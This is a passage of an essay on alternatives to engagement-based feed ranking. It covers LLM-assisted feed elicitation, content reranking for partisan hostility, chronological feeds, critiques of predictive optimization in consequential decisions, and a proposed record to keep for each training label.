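People also find it hard to describe a feed. Someone who asks for light humour may not have considered how much sarcasm to allow. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this an "articulation gap" and test whether an interview can close it. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on Bluesky, a network that lets users build their own feeds. A language model then interviewed a random subset about the feed's purpose, its topics, and what would make a post useful or unwelcome. The others revised their descriptions alone, with similar instructions. A program built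 feeds from both the original and revised descriptions.

After the interview, 48% of people preferred the new feed to the one from their original description, 29% preferred the original, and 23% had no preference. Among those who revised their descriptions alone, preferences split almost evenly, so the gain came from the questions, not the extra time. But both feeds were based on the person's own descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer either one to a feed ranked by engagement.

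Instagram offers a simpler control called "Your Algorithm", which shows users a list of topics that the system has inferred from their activity and lets them change it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, traces its spread from a test on Reels in October 2025 to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. A topic list can record that someone wants politics, but not that she wants it without the provocations. The list also starts from past activity, so users who never edit it still get recommendations based on their recorded behaviour.

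Cunningham and colleagues report that users often ignore controls over ranking, although the choices of those who do use them agree well with survey answers and measures of quality. Controls are therefore a good source of labels for the people who use them, but they can't replace the default for the rest, who may be the majority.

Feeds of this kind also depend on the user's wishes staying the same. A description written in January may not suit someone who has a baby in March, and unlike a log of behaviour, it doesn't update automatically. These feeds also take up the user's time and, in Popowski's system, require a language model to judge every candidate post, although a smaller model could eventually do that work.

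### Ranking posts by what they contain

A builder can also leave the viewer's preferences alone and move certain kinds of post up or down in the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a test of this on X. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. For about a week, the extension showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer.

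The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* summarises the results for 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder. The researchers compare the size of the change to what normally takes about three years in the United States. More hostile posts also went with more anger and sadness, and the effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. (The Decoder describes the hostile posts as "removed", but the extension re-ranked them.)

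People with the calmer feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. A company that judged the change by engagement would have rejected it, so an experiment like this needs labels from another source. In this case, they came from asking people how they felt. The answers cover a single week, and the participants knew that the extension would alter their feeds.

A drop in use may not be inevitable. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants during and after the 2024 election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five alternative rankings or to the platform's own. The aim, according to the subtitle, was to reduce polarization "without sacrificing engagement".

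Platforms have made cruder changes of the same sort. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, where it had reason to distrust them, but kept using them for other posts. Another approach is to consider who engages with a post as well as how many people do. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments which drew engagement from people of differing politics tended to be of much higher quality than those which appealed to one side. This approach still uses recorded actions, but a post can't score well just by provoking one side.

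Ranking posts by their content doesn't assume that a viewer's past actions reveal what she wants. It does require a definition of hostility, and people disagree about that, as they do about hate speech. Whoever writes the definition decides what everyone sees less of. Once the classifier is in use, authors may also learn to express the same contempt in words it doesn't catch, which would make it less accurate.

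### Showing the newest posts first

A chronological feed needs no prediction. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that in September 2026 Australia's government was moving ahead with a plan to keep algorithmic ranking off unless users opt in. Meta and other companies reply that people say they prefer chronological feeds but always use them less.

Chronological feeds do reduce use, as the companies say. Facebook found in 2018 that time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days on a mostly chronological feed and was still falling when the test ended. At Twitter, people in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Hutchinson asks whether this is a bad thing. It need not be for users, because in the model of a divided user a shorter session can be worth more. But people with these feeds were also less likely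 to keep coming back, which is harder to explain as a reduction in idle scrolling.

Removing the ranking can also remove protections against bad posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2020 experiments on Meta's platforms, where a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in the chronological feed. The ranked feeds in these comparisons used measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, so the figures don't show that predicting engagement keeps bad posts away. They do suggest that a regulator who wants to end ranking by predicted engagement should take care to keep the quality measures.

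A less obvious drawback of chronological feeds is that accounts that post more often take up more space. If someone follows 100 accounts, and one posts 50 times a day while the others post once a day, that one account fills a third of her feed. She followed it once, perhaps years ago, and the feed still shows her everything it posts because of that single action. A chronological feed therefore still relies on a recorded action, and the feed-switching experiment on X suggests that an algorithm may have influenced whom she follows.

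If Australia's plan to turn ranking off by default takes effect, the number of people who turn it back on will be useful evidence of whether people want it, because changing a setting is more deliberate than scrolling. A low number would be ambiguous, since many people never change their settings. Leaving ranking on by default for a random sample of new accounts would provide a much better comparison.

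### Deciding about individual people

A poor prediction in a feed usually wastes a few seconds of someone's time, but courts, lenders and employers use predictions to make decisions that are much harder to undo. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that predictive optimization tends to fail by its own standards. They use the term to mean predicting an individual's future with machine learning and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They examined eight consequential examples, including software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that their objections applied to all of them.

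The outcome recorded in a predictive system's training data may not be the one that matters, and the people the system judges may differ from those in the data. Many life outcomes are also hard to predict, and people change their behaviour to suit what is measured. Systems can also perform worse for some groups in ways that technical adjustments cannot fully repair.

Two further objections concern the decision more than the data. The first is that an accurate prediction doesn't determine what to do. If a model correctly predicts that a defendant will miss his hearing, the court could detain him, send him a reminder or pay his bus fare, and the judge can't tell from the prediction alone which would work. The second is that people need to be able to contest decisions about them. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure, but she can hardly dispute that people with similar records often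 default. A lender that investigated every such complaint properly would lose much of the saving that made automation attractive.

Wang and her co-authors conclude that developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful, instead of leaving critics to show that it is.

The usual reply is that human decisions may be worse. A defendant's freedom can depend on which bail judge he gets. Officials have biases too, and nobody can inspect their reasoning the way they can test a model. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull corrected algorithms for New York bail cases and removed the discrimination they measured, but nobody can promise the same of a judge. Rejecting a model for its mistakes without checking how many the present system makes could leave people worse off.

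This is a good argument against banning such predictions outright, but it doesn't justify any particular system. The claim "may be worse" must be tested in each case, and a model that beats judges at predicting a faulty label has not been shown to lead to better decisions. One fair test is a randomised trial in which only some officials see the model's advice. The trial should include options that need no prediction about individuals, such as sending every defendant a reminder, since the choice is rarely just between a model and an unaided judge.

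### A record to keep for each label

All these alternatives use labels of some kind, even if the label is a "follow" from years ago or a rater's view of what counts as hostile. A builder should write a short record for each one before training starts, while it is still easy to say what would count as failure. These are invented entries for a reply and a survey answer:

| | "Replied within a day" | "Satisfied with this post" |
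|---|---|---|
| What it stands for | Wanting more posts like this one | The viewer's opinion just after reading |
| Who could receive it | Posts the old ranking showed, and viewers who scrolled far enough to notice them | Viewers who saw the survey and chose to answer, about 2% of those asked |
| Where it was collected | Phone app, two countries, March to May, no election | Phone app, same countries, evenings only |
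| What would show it has failed | Fewer than half of a random sample of repliers say they want more such posts | The satisfied share among people paid to answer is at least 5 points lower |

Each entry in the last row needs a number, a date for the check and the name of someone with the authority to stop training on the label. Otherwise, a team that has worked on a model for months will usually find a reason to keep it.
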